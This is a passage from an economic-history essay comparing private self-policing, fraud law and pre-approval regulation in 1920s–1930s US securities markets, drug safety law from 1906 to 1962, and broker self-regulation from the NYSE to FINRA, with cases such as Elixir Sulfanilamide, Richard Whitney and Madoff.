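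The credit men relied more on the courts. Between 1925 and 1929 their investigations led to nearly 1,600 indictments, and by June 1929 prosecutors had won more than 734 convictions, over 80 per cent of the cases that had reached trial. Prosecutors said this rate was much better than they had managed without the association's help. So private money did raise the chance of punishment, at least for swindlers who defrauded other businesses.

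Its effect on fraud is much less certain. The credit men reported that cases referred to their investigators fell by 32 per cent between 1925 and 1928, but creditors may simply have reported a smaller share of cases. A study of two fraudulent share promotions found that a disproportionate number of victims lived in places without a bureau. This suggests that the bureaus deterred swindlers locally, though perhaps only by sending them elsewhere. Neither the bureaus nor the authorities estimated at any point in the 1920s that total losses had fallen.

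The bureaus failed worst at policing the companies that funded them. They pursued small firms and obvious crooks, and the credit men singled out Syrian and Jewish immigrants for suspicion. The bureaus left big corporations alone, apart from some large retailers. The New York bureau avoided shares listed on the major exchanges and told people to trust respectable bankers. It didn't warn the public that leading banks were pushing risky Latin American bonds on their customers, or that several New York banks were manipulating share prices. Congressional investigators exposed these practices in the early 1930s.

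An incident in 1927 shows how the bureau treated its patrons. One of its employees told a reporter that he was worried about the high costs and questionable management of investment trusts, companies that pooled savers' money to buy securities. The next day, the bureau's manager publicly announced that these were only the employee's personal views. In 1930 the bureau gave a seat on its advisory board to Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange. Whitney later went to prison over his own firm's finances, though hardly anyone suspected him at the time of his appointment.

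DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model predicts this behaviour from a body that serves its members when no public agency is ready to investigate them. Critics at the time also accused the bureaus of running a protection racket, in which businesses that refused to subscribe were soon investigated. Some of these critics were swindlers with a grudge, but the bureaus answered to no public authority, and every libel suit against them failed.

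### Why Congress chose disclosure

The crash of 1929 and the hearings that followed discredited private policing and exposed the limits of the state laws. If a New York broker wrote to a customer in Kansas and the customer mailed back an order, lawyers usually considered the sale to have taken place in New York, so Dolley's successors had no authority over it. Most state laws also exempted listed securities. The scandals at leading banks are therefore weak evidence against merit review, since few officials had reviewed what those banks were selling. They are stronger evidence against relying on fraud law and reputation, the main safeguards in that part of the market.

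When Congress took up a federal securities law in 1933, some members wanted a fraud law like New York's, and others wanted merit tests like those in Kansas. The first draft included merit tests. President Roosevelt's advisers then brought in protégés of the law professor Felix Frankfurter to rewrite the bill. The new draft followed British company law, which relied on public disclosure.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company offering new securities to the public had to file a registration statement describing its business and finances. It could not sell them until the statement took effect, normally after twenty days. The FTC, and from 1934 the new SEC, could block the sale if the statement was false or left out something important, but not because the investment was a poor one.

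The Act covered several gaps in fraud law that the home-battery maker Northlight illustrated. A company could no longer safely stay silent about an important fact, because it had to answer the questions on the registration form. If the registration statement was wrong, the company had to compensate investors even if it had believed the statement was true. Its directors and the banks selling the issue could escape liability only by showing that they had made a reasonable investigation. The Act also banned fraud in the sale of any security, registered or not, and left the state laws in force.

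To justify the bill, the House committee reported that Americans had bought about $50 billion of new securities in the decade after the First World War and that half of them had proved worthless. It called the worthless securities essentially fraudulent. The $25 billion figure became famous, but the committee did not show how it had arrived at it. There are also good reasons to doubt that it measures fraud, since the report came out in May 1933, near the bottom of the Depression, when thousands of honest companies had failed too. Anti-fraud campaigners in the 1920s estimated losses from securities fraud at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, or $10 billion to $20 billion over a decade. Balleisen regards even those estimates as poorly founded. Investors had certainly lost a great deal of money, but nobody knew how much of the loss was due to fraud.

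### Who wanted the state laws

The law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in 1991 that the original case for the state laws rested on inflated claims of fraud. They thought small banks had promoted the laws to stop their customers from moving savings into shares and bonds.

There is some support for this in Kansas. Dolley, a banker, campaigned for the law after a survey of the state's banks convinced him that people were withdrawing deposits to buy securities. He promised to keep "Kansas money for Kansas investments". His office also claimed to have investigated between 1,400 and 1,500 companies by 1912 and to have given permits to fewer than 100 of them, or at most about 7 per cent. But when Thomas Mulvey examined the office's records for the first two years, he found only 111 applications, of which 49, or 44 per cent, had been approved. The two counts may not measure the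 same thing, because some companies may have given up before applying, but Dolley also had an obvious interest in reporting the larger one.

*The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws* (Mahoney, 2003) tested the banking theory across the country using event history analysis, which estimates how a state's characteristics affected its chance of passing a law in a given year. States with strong progressive movements, which favoured government regulation of business generally, were more likely to pass one. The number of small banks had more influence on which type of law a state chose. Mahoney also presents evidence that stricter laws raised small banks' profits. On this account, reformers got the laws passed and bankers helped decide how strict they were.

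### What the state laws did to business

A law that small banks wanted for selfish reasons might still have protected investors. Agrawal (2013), in *The impact of investor protection law on corporate policy and performance*, studied mining companies because mining was notorious for fraud. The sample covered 152 companies in 25 states. The states passed their laws in different years, so Agrawal could compare companies in states that had just passed a law with companies in states that had not yet done so. After a law passed, companies paid higher dividends, sold more shares and grew. Investors also valued them more highly, apparently because they were less afraid that managers would steal the money.

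Court rulings in two states helped to rule out other explanations. Michigan and West Virginia passed laws in 1913, courts struck them down, and both states passed new ones in 1915. Companies there raised dividends and issued more shares only after the 1915 laws. But their market values rose from 1913, which Agrawal suggests was because investors expected the states to try again.

Mahoney and Mei made a similar comparison but reached the opposite conclusion, because they studied whole states rather than companies already large enough to appear in investors' manuals.

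| Study | Measure | Estimated effect of a state law |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal | Shares outstanding | 10 to 14% higher |
| Agrawal | Company assets | 19 to 37% higher |
| Agrawal | Market value relative to cash flow | 14 to 39% higher |
| Mahoney and Mei | Manufacturing capital in the state | about 24% lower |
| Mahoney and Mei | Dividends received by residents | about 22% lower |
| Mahoney and Mei | Business failures per 1,000 firms a year | 2.6 more, compared with an average of 9 in 1909 |

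Both could be right. Officials may have approved well-known companies with little scrutiny and refused small or risky ones, which then ran short of money. An official would be blamed if a company he approved collapsed, but not if a good company he refused never got started. Established companies would gain from investors' confidence and from having fewer rivals for investors' savings, although Agrawal found no sign that the laws reduced the number of new companies.

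The evidence of harm is weaker than it looks in the table. In the states that acted by 1913, manufacturing capital fell about 16 per cent behind that of other states between 1909 and 1914. But it had also fallen behind before any of these laws existed, by about 18 per cent between 1899 and 1904 and another 14 per cent between 1904 and 1909. Those earlier gaps are too imprecise to be statistically significant, but they are about as large as the supposed effect of the laws.

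Mahoney and Mei also studied Kansas alone, comparing it with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path until 1909. By 1914 Kansas had 16 per cent less manufacturing capital per person than the mix. They repeated the exercise for 21 other states, as if each had passed the law, and found no gap as striking. But Mississippi made up half of the mix, and it is an odd match for a wheat state on the Great Plains.

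The most useful evidence for comparing fraud law with registration would come from states that chose only a fraud law. Agrawal treats Maine as one and finds that its companies gained about as much as those elsewhere, which suggests that the gains came from punishing fraud and that official approval added little. But Maine is a doubtful example. It passed its law by 1913, and Mahoney and Mei say that every state law passed by then required approval of offerings or licences for dealers. Smith also does not list Maine among the fraud-law states. Maine's results may instead show the effect of licensing dealers.

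Mahoney and Mei report that dividends fell after the laws passed in groups of states that included New York, New Jersey and Maryland, all of which Smith lists. Officials in those three states had no power to refuse an offering, so refusals can't fully explain the fall.

### New issues before and after 1933

Stigler tested the federal law in 1964, seven years before he published his theory of capture. He reasoned that if disclosure protected investors, buyers of newly issued shares should have done better after the law passed than before. He took large new issues by industrial companies from 1923 to 1928 and from 1949 to 1955, and compared their prices with the overall market over the following five years to remove the effect of general booms and crashes.

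New shares were a bad investment in both the 1920s and the 1950s. After one year, buyers had lost about 18 per cent relative to the market. After five years, again relative to the market, shares from the 1920s were worth a little under 60 per cent of their original value, and those from the 1950s about 70 per cent. Stigler judged that the later investors had done little better, and concluded that the SEC's review of new issues had not been shown to help them.

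The economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year. They found errors in Stigler's data and pointed out that, even on his own figures, the later buyers did better in every year after the first. Results also varied less, with fewer disastrous losses. Stigler corrected the figures but kept his conclusion. He had already noticed the narrower spread and thought it might mean that risky new companies had stopped selling shares to the public. Investors would then avoid some disasters but also miss the occasional great success.

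Comparing two periods more than twenty years apart leaves room for many other explanations. In 1989 the economist Carol Simon compared periods closer together, using shares issued between 1926 and 1933 and shares issued between 1934 and 1939. For shares on the New York Stock Exchange, which set its own listing standards, the Act made no clear difference to average returns. New companies on smaller exchanges had been very poor investments before the Act, but after it their shares did about as well as their risk would justify. Returns also varied less in both groups after the Act. This is good evidence that an exchange with a reputation to protect could do part of a regulator's work, and that buyers elsewhere needed more protection than fraud law gave them.

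The Act may also have served established firms. According to UVA Law, where he teaches, Mahoney argues that it protected prestigious investment banks and their dealers from newer rivals that sold directly to the public and had been taking their business in the late 1920s. He and Simon could both be right, because a rule that makes unknown companies' shares safer to buy can also make it harder for new banks to compete to sell them.

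## Medicines, 1905 to 1938: professional standards, mislabelling law and premarket review

Drug regulation in the United States followed a similar sequence to securities regulation during the same years. Doctors set up a private standard for drugs in 1905, and Congress banned false labels in 1906. In 1938, after a liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress began requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

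### The doctors' seal

In 1905 some drug makers sold mainly to doctors and advertised in medical journals. Others sold "patent medicines", usually with secret recipes, straight to the public. The American Medical Association (AMA) created its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to judge the products sold to doctors.

Simmons (1905) announced the Council to other medical editors in *Letter from Chicago*. Technically, it only advised the American Medical Association's journal on which advertisements to accept. In practice, it would examine any preparation, advertised or not, and list those it approved in a book for doctors. Its rules, which the association printed in *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines*, covered a product's composition, advertising to the public and unwarranted claims of cure. A maker whose product passed could print "Accepted by the Council" on the bottle.

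The Council had advantages that most private codes lack. It judged other people's products, so it had no cheating members to protect. No manufacturer could pay anything towards an examination (Fishbein, *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*). Government chemists also did its analyses until it had its own laboratory, and they kept a seat on the Council (FDLI Update, 2005).

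But the AMA paid for this work with income from its publications, which sold advertising. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes* describes how drug advertisements covered a growing share of the AMA's costs after 1924, when Fishbein took over as editor. Whenever the Council rejected a product, the AMA lost a possible advertiser. This was a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove the Council ever approved a bad drug.

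The Council's main penalty was to keep a product out of the AMA's journal, which hurt a maker much less if other journals still accepted its advertising. *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905) complained that hardly any other journals had mentioned the Council's report on mixtures containing acetanilid, a risky painkiller. *Inconsistency, Thou Art* (1907) accused Michigan's state medical journal of breaking its own advertising rules, which followed the Council's verdicts. When the AMA asked every medical journal to refuse remedies that the Council had not passed, *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) replied that the independent press "can not and should not" comply. The last two articles were hostile to the Council and may exaggerate how often journals ignored it, but they do show that the AMA couldn't give other editors orders and that a strict journal risked losing advertisers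 to a lax one.

The AMA had even less power over patent medicines, because a company that sold through newspapers didn't need doctors' approval. A separate AMA bureau analysed secret remedies and published their ingredients, much as the Better Business Bureaus warned the public about swindlers, but neither could stop a sale. Fishbein himself thought that a new law covering advertisements might give consumers the protection they needed.

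### A law against false labels

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 made it a crime to ship a drug across state lines if its label was "false or misleading in any particular". The government didn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone. Sellers didn't need a licence, but their labels had to state how much alcohol, morphine, cocaine and certain other drugs a medicine contained.

Officials immediately began using the Act against false cures. In nearly thirty cases, sellers pleaded guilty or did not contest the seizure of their goods. One seller had advertised a "pneumonia cure" that supposedly fed the lungs.

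Then a Missouri seller contested the charge. He sold tablets and liquids as "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", and the indictment alleged that he knew they were worthless. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the case by six votes to three. It held that the Act banned false statements about what a medicine was, but not about what it could cure.

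Justice Holmes gave several reasons for reading the Act so narrowly. The Act's specific examples of false labelling all concerned a product's identity, such as where it came from or what it contained. A shipper could break the law without knowing it, and Holmes thought that risk fair for wrong ingredients but harsh for "mistaken praise". Congress had also given the first decision on each case to government chemists, who could test a medicine's contents but were not an obvious choice to judge whether it cured cancer. Finally, Holmes doubted that Congress had wanted to set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart".

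Justice Hughes answered in dissent that Congress had considered a version limited to ingredients and had deliberately broadened it. He agreed that courts should acquit wherever medical opinion was divided. But he called some claims of cure "downright falsehoods" and saw no reason to protect a seller whose product every doctor would call useless.

Johnson's labels also carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". A cancer patient could easily have taken these words as official backing for a claim that the Court held was outside the Act. This supports Cato and Greenspan's argument that people check less carefully when they think the government is watching.

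### The seller who believed in his remedy

President Taft asked Congress to repair the law, warning that "there are none so credulous as sufferers from disease" (quoted in *Kar-Ru Chemical Co. v. United States*). Congress responded in August 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned claims of cure that were "false and fraudulent". Officials now had to show that the medicine didn't work and also that the seller had meant to deceive, which is the hardest element of fraud to prove.

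The makers of Eckman's Alterative, whose label promised to prevent pneumonia, challenged the amendment and lost. In *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the government must prove an actual intent to deceive, but allowed it to do so from the surrounding facts. That helped the government against sellers whose claims nobody could sincerely believe, but a careful seller could still prepare a defence on the label itself. The pills in *Eleven Gross Packages v. United States*, sold for partial paralysis and other conditions, came with a statement that the maker offered them "with full confidence" that they worked.

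The Banbar case shows how a maker's sincerity, or the appearance of it, could defeat a prosecution. He sold Banbar as a treatment for diabetes, for which insulin was the only useful drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which by then enforced the Act, took him to court. According to the FDA's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018), the agency proved that Banbar had no effect and disproved the maker's evidence that it did, but lost because it had not shown that he intended to defraud anyone. The National Library of Medicine's *Alleged misbranding of Banbar* (1934) records the jury's verdict of not guilty. A diabetic who gave up insulin for Banbar was in the same danger regardless of the maker's intent.

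Two doctors named Kaadt, who also sold a diabetes treatment, later tried a similar defence. They argued in *United States v. Kaadt* that they honestly believed in their treatment and that doctors always disagree about treatments. But by then the 1938 Act had removed the need to prove intent. A jury convicted them, and the National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of Kaadt Diabetic Treatment* shows that each received three years in prison.

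Most sellers under the old law didn't need such arguments. The 1906 Act covered labels and packages but not separate advertisements, so the makers of Lydia Pinkham's Vegetable Compound, a famous tonic for women, removed their claims from the bottle and later repeated them on the radio. Others treated penalties as a business expense. Between 1917 and 1934 the FDA took action 23 times against Pabst's Okay Specific, a worthless gonorrhoea remedy. In another case, a company that pleaded guilty over thirteen remedies paid $400, or about $31 for each, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of (1) Stearns' Astringosol*. In Becker's terms, the penalty was so small that the law wouldn't deter sellers even if the chance of punishment was high.

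General fraud law filled one gap in the 1906 Act, which did not cover medical devices. In the early 1930s the FDA worked with the postal service to prosecute people who sold quack machines by mail.

Neither kind of law applied to a dangerous product with an accurate label. Radithor, a radioactive drink, killed the well-known businessman and athlete Eben Byers by radium poisoning. Its label accurately called it radioactive water, so the 1906 Act allowed its sale.

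### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company, a respectable Tennessee firm, caused a much larger disaster without meaning to deceive anyone about the danger. Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for streptococcal infections, as a tablet and a powder. That June a Massengill salesman reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid.

According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but did not test whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could destroy the kidneys, and a few simple animal experiments would have shown the same thing. In early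 September the company began sending out 633 shipments of the raspberry-flavoured liquid.

The elixir's maker had not submitted it to the AMA's Council and was not required to. The AMA was still the first national body to learn of the deaths, on 11 October, when doctors in Tulsa reported that several patients had died after taking an unfamiliar medicine. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard about the deaths only on 14 October, from a doctor in New York. The profession's private system therefore worked well for detecting the danger and warning the public, but it had done nothing to prevent the first sale.

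The company had already sent telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it was lethal. At the FDA's insistence it sent stronger ones. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then went looking for the rest, checking thousands of order slips and tracing patients from notes such as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". They and others recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. By the count in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), those 6 gallons killed 105 patients, many of them children with sore throats.

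The FDA could seize the medicine only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none, so the label was false. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power over it. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, called mislabelling a "technical and trivial charge". That choice of word probably saved many lives. If the recovered stock had killed at the same rate as the first 6 gallons, it could have killed about 4,000 more people, although the AMA's warning and the company's own recall would have prevented some of those deaths.

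Massengill most resembles the version of Northlight that never tested its battery. Massengill's only false statement was about alcohol, which had nothing to do with the deaths. Analysis confirmed the company's account of the ingredients, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, but the AMA got that account only by wiring the company after patients had died. A rule requiring labels to list every ingredient might have alerted a doctor who knew the research on diethylene glycol, but the name would have meant nothing to most patients.

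Samuel Massengill, the owner, said his company could not have foreseen the results and bore no responsibility. He pleaded guilty in two cases to adulteration and misbranding. The notices in the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* record fines of $16,800 and $9,300, a total of $26,100, about $250 for each death. TIME reported that by October 1938 victims' families had also collected more than $150,000 in damages. Private lawsuits therefore cost the company nearly six times as much as the fines under the mislabelling law.

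Yet neither the prospect of lawsuits nor its good name had led Massengill to run a cheap test. A Mississippi doctor who lost six patients wrote that the medicine had come from a "great and reputable pharmaceutical firm". Greenspan argued that reputation keeps businessmen from selling unsafe drugs, but that holds only if they know which drugs are unsafe. Massengill did not know that its medicine was unsafe and saw no reason to find out.

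### Safety before sale

Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 Act since 1933. Cavers, who helped to draft the first bill, describes the effort in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The drafters kept the FDA's role of policing violations after they occurred. Cavers thought that a licensing system would protect consumers much better if it could work, but that Congress would never have accepted one and that the scientific problems might be insoluble.

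Even the milder bill took five years to pass. Drug makers, food companies and cosmetics firms all fought parts of it, and most newspapers ignored it, which Cavers blamed largely on their fear of losing advertising. Firms with high standards might have gained from stricter rules for their competitors, but they worried more about the burden on themselves. Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit therefore fits this law poorly. Companies stopped short of killing the bill, in Cavers's opinion because they feared losing customers' trust.

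The elixir deaths led Congress to add a section on new drugs to the stalled bill, which President Roosevelt signed as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Anyone who wanted to sell a new drug now had to show the FDA beforehand that it was safe for the uses on its label. The Act also banned drugs that were dangerous to health, even if their labels were accurate, and removed the need to prove intent in cases of false claims on labels. The FTC regulated advertising under the separate law that Congress had passed that March.

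| Product | What was wrong | Result under the old law | Relevant change in 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Johnson's cancer treatment | False claim of cure | Case dismissed | False claims of cure on labels are illegal |
| Banbar | False claim of cure, intent unproved | Acquittal | No proof of intent needed |
| Radithor | Dangerous, but accurately labelled | Legal | Dangerous drugs are illegal |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Untested poison | Fines over the word "elixir" | Maker must show safety before sale |

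Only the last of these changes set up a system in which officials acted before anyone was hurt. Ballentine, writing in the FDA's own magazine, credits it with sparing the United States a disaster like the one in Germany and England around 1960, when the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

### What it cost to require proof that drugs work

Thalidomide led Congress to tighten the law again in 1962, requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The best-known evidence that drug regulation does more harm than good concerns the 1962 rule.

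Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared drug innovation before and after the change. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs based on new chemicals each year. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16, a fall of about 60 per cent. Peltzman attributed the decline to the cost of complying with the new rules.

Some of the missing drugs might have been useless, so Peltzman also estimated what patients had gained and lost. Suppose a drug costs $6 and a patient for whom it works would have paid up to $10. The patient gains $4, which economists call consumer surplus. The patient loses that $4 if the rules keep the drug off the market, but saves $6 if they keep out a useless drug at the same price. Peltzman estimated these amounts for the whole market, supplementing the figures with experts' ratings of drugs. He concluded that the benefits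 lost on good drugs greatly exceeded the waste avoided on bad ones, and that the net harm was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on everything Americans spent on drugs.

One weakness of this method is that it relies on what people are willing to pay. Supporters of the 1962 law thought doctors and patients often couldn't tell whether a drug worked. If so, their spending is a poor guide to its value. The experts' ratings reduce this problem but don't remove it.

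Drug research might also have slowed down without the law. Introductions of other new products, such as combinations of existing drugs, had already fallen from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62. To separate the law's effect from such trends, economists later compared the United States with Britain, which regulated new drugs less strictly. Research productivity fell in both countries but fell further in America, so the law probably caused only part of the decline.

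Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, agreed that regulation had been a major cause of higher costs and risks. They also found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Big firms could bear the cost of proof more easily than small ones.

More recent work broadly agrees but tests different rules. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that easier approval of generic drugs, which are copies of existing ones, brought in more competitors from 2017 and lowered prices. This discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more than they lost. The study also finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. Those vaccines still had to pass large trials, so their success supports faster review rather than no review.

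None of this is evidence against the 1938 safety rule, because Peltzman measured the cost of what Congress added in 1962, chiefly the requirement to prove effectiveness. The safety rule was in force throughout his earlier period, when companies introduced 42 new chemical drugs a year. They might have introduced more without it, but his comparison can't show that because both periods came after 1938.

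## Stockbrokers and auditors: self-regulation with and without a public supervisor

Unlike the doctors' Council, which judged products that other people made, stockbrokers judged each other, and until 1934 public officials hardly interfered. American auditors ran a similar system until 2002. In both trades Congress eventually gave a public agency authority over the private rules, so we can compare each trade before and after the change.

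### A club with its own rules

In 1792, twenty-four New York brokers agreed to deal mainly with one another and to charge a minimum commission. *Self-Regulation of the American Retail Securities Markets* (Irwin, Lane and colleagues, 2012) traces the New York Stock Exchange to this agreement. Its members formally organised in 1817 under seventeen rules, and hoped that strict admission standards would make punishment unnecessary. By the 1860s, joining cost $3,000. Financial History (2016) compares this fee to a bond, because a member who broke the rules would forfeit it.

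The members enforced some rules much better than others. They fined each other $5 for smoking in the boardroom and severely punished anyone who undercut the minimum commission. But between 1817 and 1860 they claimed to have found only two fictitious sales, and they punished neither, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*.

The Exchange's rules for listed companies did more for the public. By 1914 a company needed permission before issuing more shares, and by the 1920s it had to publish various reports. Carol Simon's study of share returns before and after the Securities Act of 1933 suggests these rules had some value.

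The Exchange was far more lenient about its members' own trading. In a stock pool, a group of traders bought a company's shares, traded them heavily to push up the price, then sold them to the public. Before the First World War, a congressional committee found that the Exchange's authorities knew about pools and did nothing effective to stop them. After the 1929 crash, President Hoover asked the Exchange to ban pools, and it refused.

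Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, told senators investigating the market that "the Exchange is a perfect institution" (SEC Historical Society, *431 Days*). He made a better case in his statement to Congress on the 1934 exchange bill, pointing out that owners of listed shares had been able to sell them throughout the Depression, while property owners often couldn't find a buyer at any price (Whitney 1934). He warned that heavy-handed rules might destroy that market and hurt millions of investors. He also objected that the bill gave officials so much power over listed companies that they would in effect share in managing them.

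### What Whitney's colleagues knew

Whitney was stealing from his customers when he said this. The SEC's *Report on Investigation* (1938) found that he first misused a customer's securities in 1926 and did so regularly from 1930. His firm was insolvent for at least three and a half years before the Exchange suspended it in March 1938. He pleaded guilty to grand larceny and was sentenced to five to ten years in Sing Sing.

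One of his victims was the Exchange's own Gratuity Fund, which supported the families of dead members. George Lutes, a clerk who earned $43 a week, knew that Whitney was holding on to the fund's bonds for too long, but took eight months to tell the trustees. *Undoing of Broker*, a news report from the time, quotes Lutes's testimony that he "was afraid of Whitney."

In November 1937 the fund demanded its property back. Whitney's brother George, a partner in the bank J. P. Morgan & Co., borrowed $1,082,000 from another partner, Thomas Lamont, so that Richard could return the property. The SEC concluded that both partners had known of the misconduct and never reported it to the Exchange. J. P. Morgan testified that he wouldn't have reported it either. The SEC blamed an "unwritten code of silence" among members.

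Time's *Code of Silence* also printed the bank's reply that nobody could have concealed the matter from the Exchange, because the Exchange's own officers had demanded the property and obtained a promise of its return. If that is right, the bankers are cleared of concealment, but the Exchange is implicated because its officers had grounds for suspicion almost four months before they acted.

The Exchange eventually caught Whitney when its accountant went through his books, soon after it began requiring regular financial statements from every member. The SEC had existed for almost the whole time that Whitney's firm was insolvent, but it heard about the thefts only the evening before the public did. The case is therefore evidence against leaving brokers to police themselves, and also against a supervisor that waits for them to report.

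Whitney was not typical. The same SEC report twice praised brokers' record of avoiding financial failure, and an SEC draft (1938) conceded that no system could be made "crook-proof". The Exchange's treatment of his colleagues is more damaging to it. It had already expelled Whitney and suspended two of his partners when the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, sent it the evidence that November, but it took no action against the members who had kept quiet. Douglas (1938) explained that the SEC had no authority to decide whether anyone had broken the Exchange's rules.

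### A supervisor above the club

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 was a compromise. According to *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry* (Jennings, 1964), the first draft would have stopped brokers from also trading on their own account. John Dickinson, an official in Roosevelt's administration, argued that a government that tried to police everything directly would break down under the load. He wanted the exchanges to do the policing and the government to "come down on them like a ton of bricks" if they failed.

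Congress largely agreed. Exchanges had to register with the SEC and make their members obey federal law and the exchanges' own rules. The SEC could order changes to some of the exchanges' rules and suspend an exchange for up to a year, though suspension was so drastic that it was hard to threaten. But the SEC could not review an exchange's decision to punish a member or let him off.

The threat of more regulation sometimes worked better than the formal powers. Traders on the Exchange's floor held half of its seats but two-thirds of the places on its board, and they blocked reform. In 1937 Douglas publicly warned the Exchange to reform itself or face direct control. The Exchange appointed a committee, and the following March, hours after expelling Whitney, it adopted a new constitution with a smaller board, professional staff and a full-time paid president.

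The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the system to brokers who traded "over the counter", meaning outside the exchanges. Many of these brokers wanted it. They had written a code under an early New Deal law, but it lost its legal force in 1935 when the Supreme Court struck the law down. Their new body, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had 2,616 member firms by the end of 1939, according to the SEC Historical Society. Membership was formally voluntary, but members could offer trade discounts only to one another, so most firms could not compete without joining. The SEC could veto the NASD's rules and review its penalties, powers it did not have over the stock exchanges.

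Douglas said the government should keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well-oiled, cleaned and ready for use". The SEC hardly ever used its power to intervene. Jennings counted one occasion in thirty years when it had overridden an exchange's rules, and called the agency "a rather tame watchdog". In the early 1960s investigators found that self-regulation at the American Stock Exchange had broken down completely while the SEC was supposed to be supervising it.

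Congress later filled the main gaps. In 1975 it gave the SEC power to approve exchanges' rules and review their penalties, and in 1983 it required almost every broker to join a self-regulatory body. In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for a recent plan to police AI companies.

### How FINRA works

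FINRA is a private, non-profit body with duties under federal law. A broker deals with it at each stage of the business:

1. **Entry.** The firm registers with the SEC and joins FINRA, and its salespeople pass examinations.
2. **Rules.** FINRA drafts a rule. The SEC invites public comments, then approves or rejects it.
3. **Inspection.** FINRA's examiners visit the firm and can demand its records. They also check advertisements, more than 75,000 of them in 2024.
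4. **Penalties.** If a case doesn't settle, a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry usually decide it. They can fine a firm, make it repay customers or expel it, and they can suspend a person or bar them from the trade.
5. **Appeal.** The accused can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. The SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty but can't increase it.

The last rule protects brokers from an unfair tribunal but does not help customers when FINRA is too lenient, although the SEC can bring its own case. In 2024 a federal appeals court strengthened the protection for brokers by blocking FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

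A bar applies across the whole country, so a barred broker can't move on and start again as the sellers of slimming cures did. FINRA's *Key Statistics* shows how often it uses its powers:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 743 | 730 |
| People barred | 246 | 227 | 182 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Fines and surrendered profits | $60.7 million | $64.4 million | $75.6 million |
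| Repayments to customers | $25.2 million | $26.2 million | $24.0 million |

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, calculates that disciplinary actions fell by 22 per cent in 2025, to 431, while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million (reported in ThinkAdvisor, 2026). It is unclear from either set of figures whether brokers are behaving better or FINRA is looking less hard for misconduct.

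### What the brokers' regulators missed

In the early 1990s the NASD owned the Nasdaq market and policed the dealers who traded on it. A dealer quotes one price for buying a share and a slightly higher one for selling it, and keeps the difference. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the smallest gap between the two prices was 12.5 cents. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded shares. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap at 25 cents or more. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them therefore paid at least $125 more than with a 12.5-cent gap.

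When newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the best-known shares abruptly began quoting odd eighths. The Justice Department and the SEC investigated, and in 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to enforce its rules against dealers who had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement and to separate its regulatory arm from the market. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. The case supports the argument for relying on general law, because two academics spotted a practice that neither the private regulator nor its public supervisor had stopped, and the largest penalty came under general competition law.

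Neither fraud law nor SEC supervision stopped Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, from paying earlier customers with later customers' deposits. This was fraud under laws that had existed for generations, yet he continued until he confessed in December 2008, by which time he had lost more than $17 billion of his customers' deposits. Irwin and colleagues report that the SEC had enough information to justify an extensive investigation as early as 1992. The SEC's inspector general later found that its staff had never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff's trades existed.

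FINRA and its predecessor also inspected Madoff's brokerage without discovering the fraud. FINRA had a partial excuse, because it has authority only over brokers and Madoff ran the scheme through an investment advisory business. The SEC had authority over both businesses. Two layers of supervision can therefore fail together, especially if each relies on the other.

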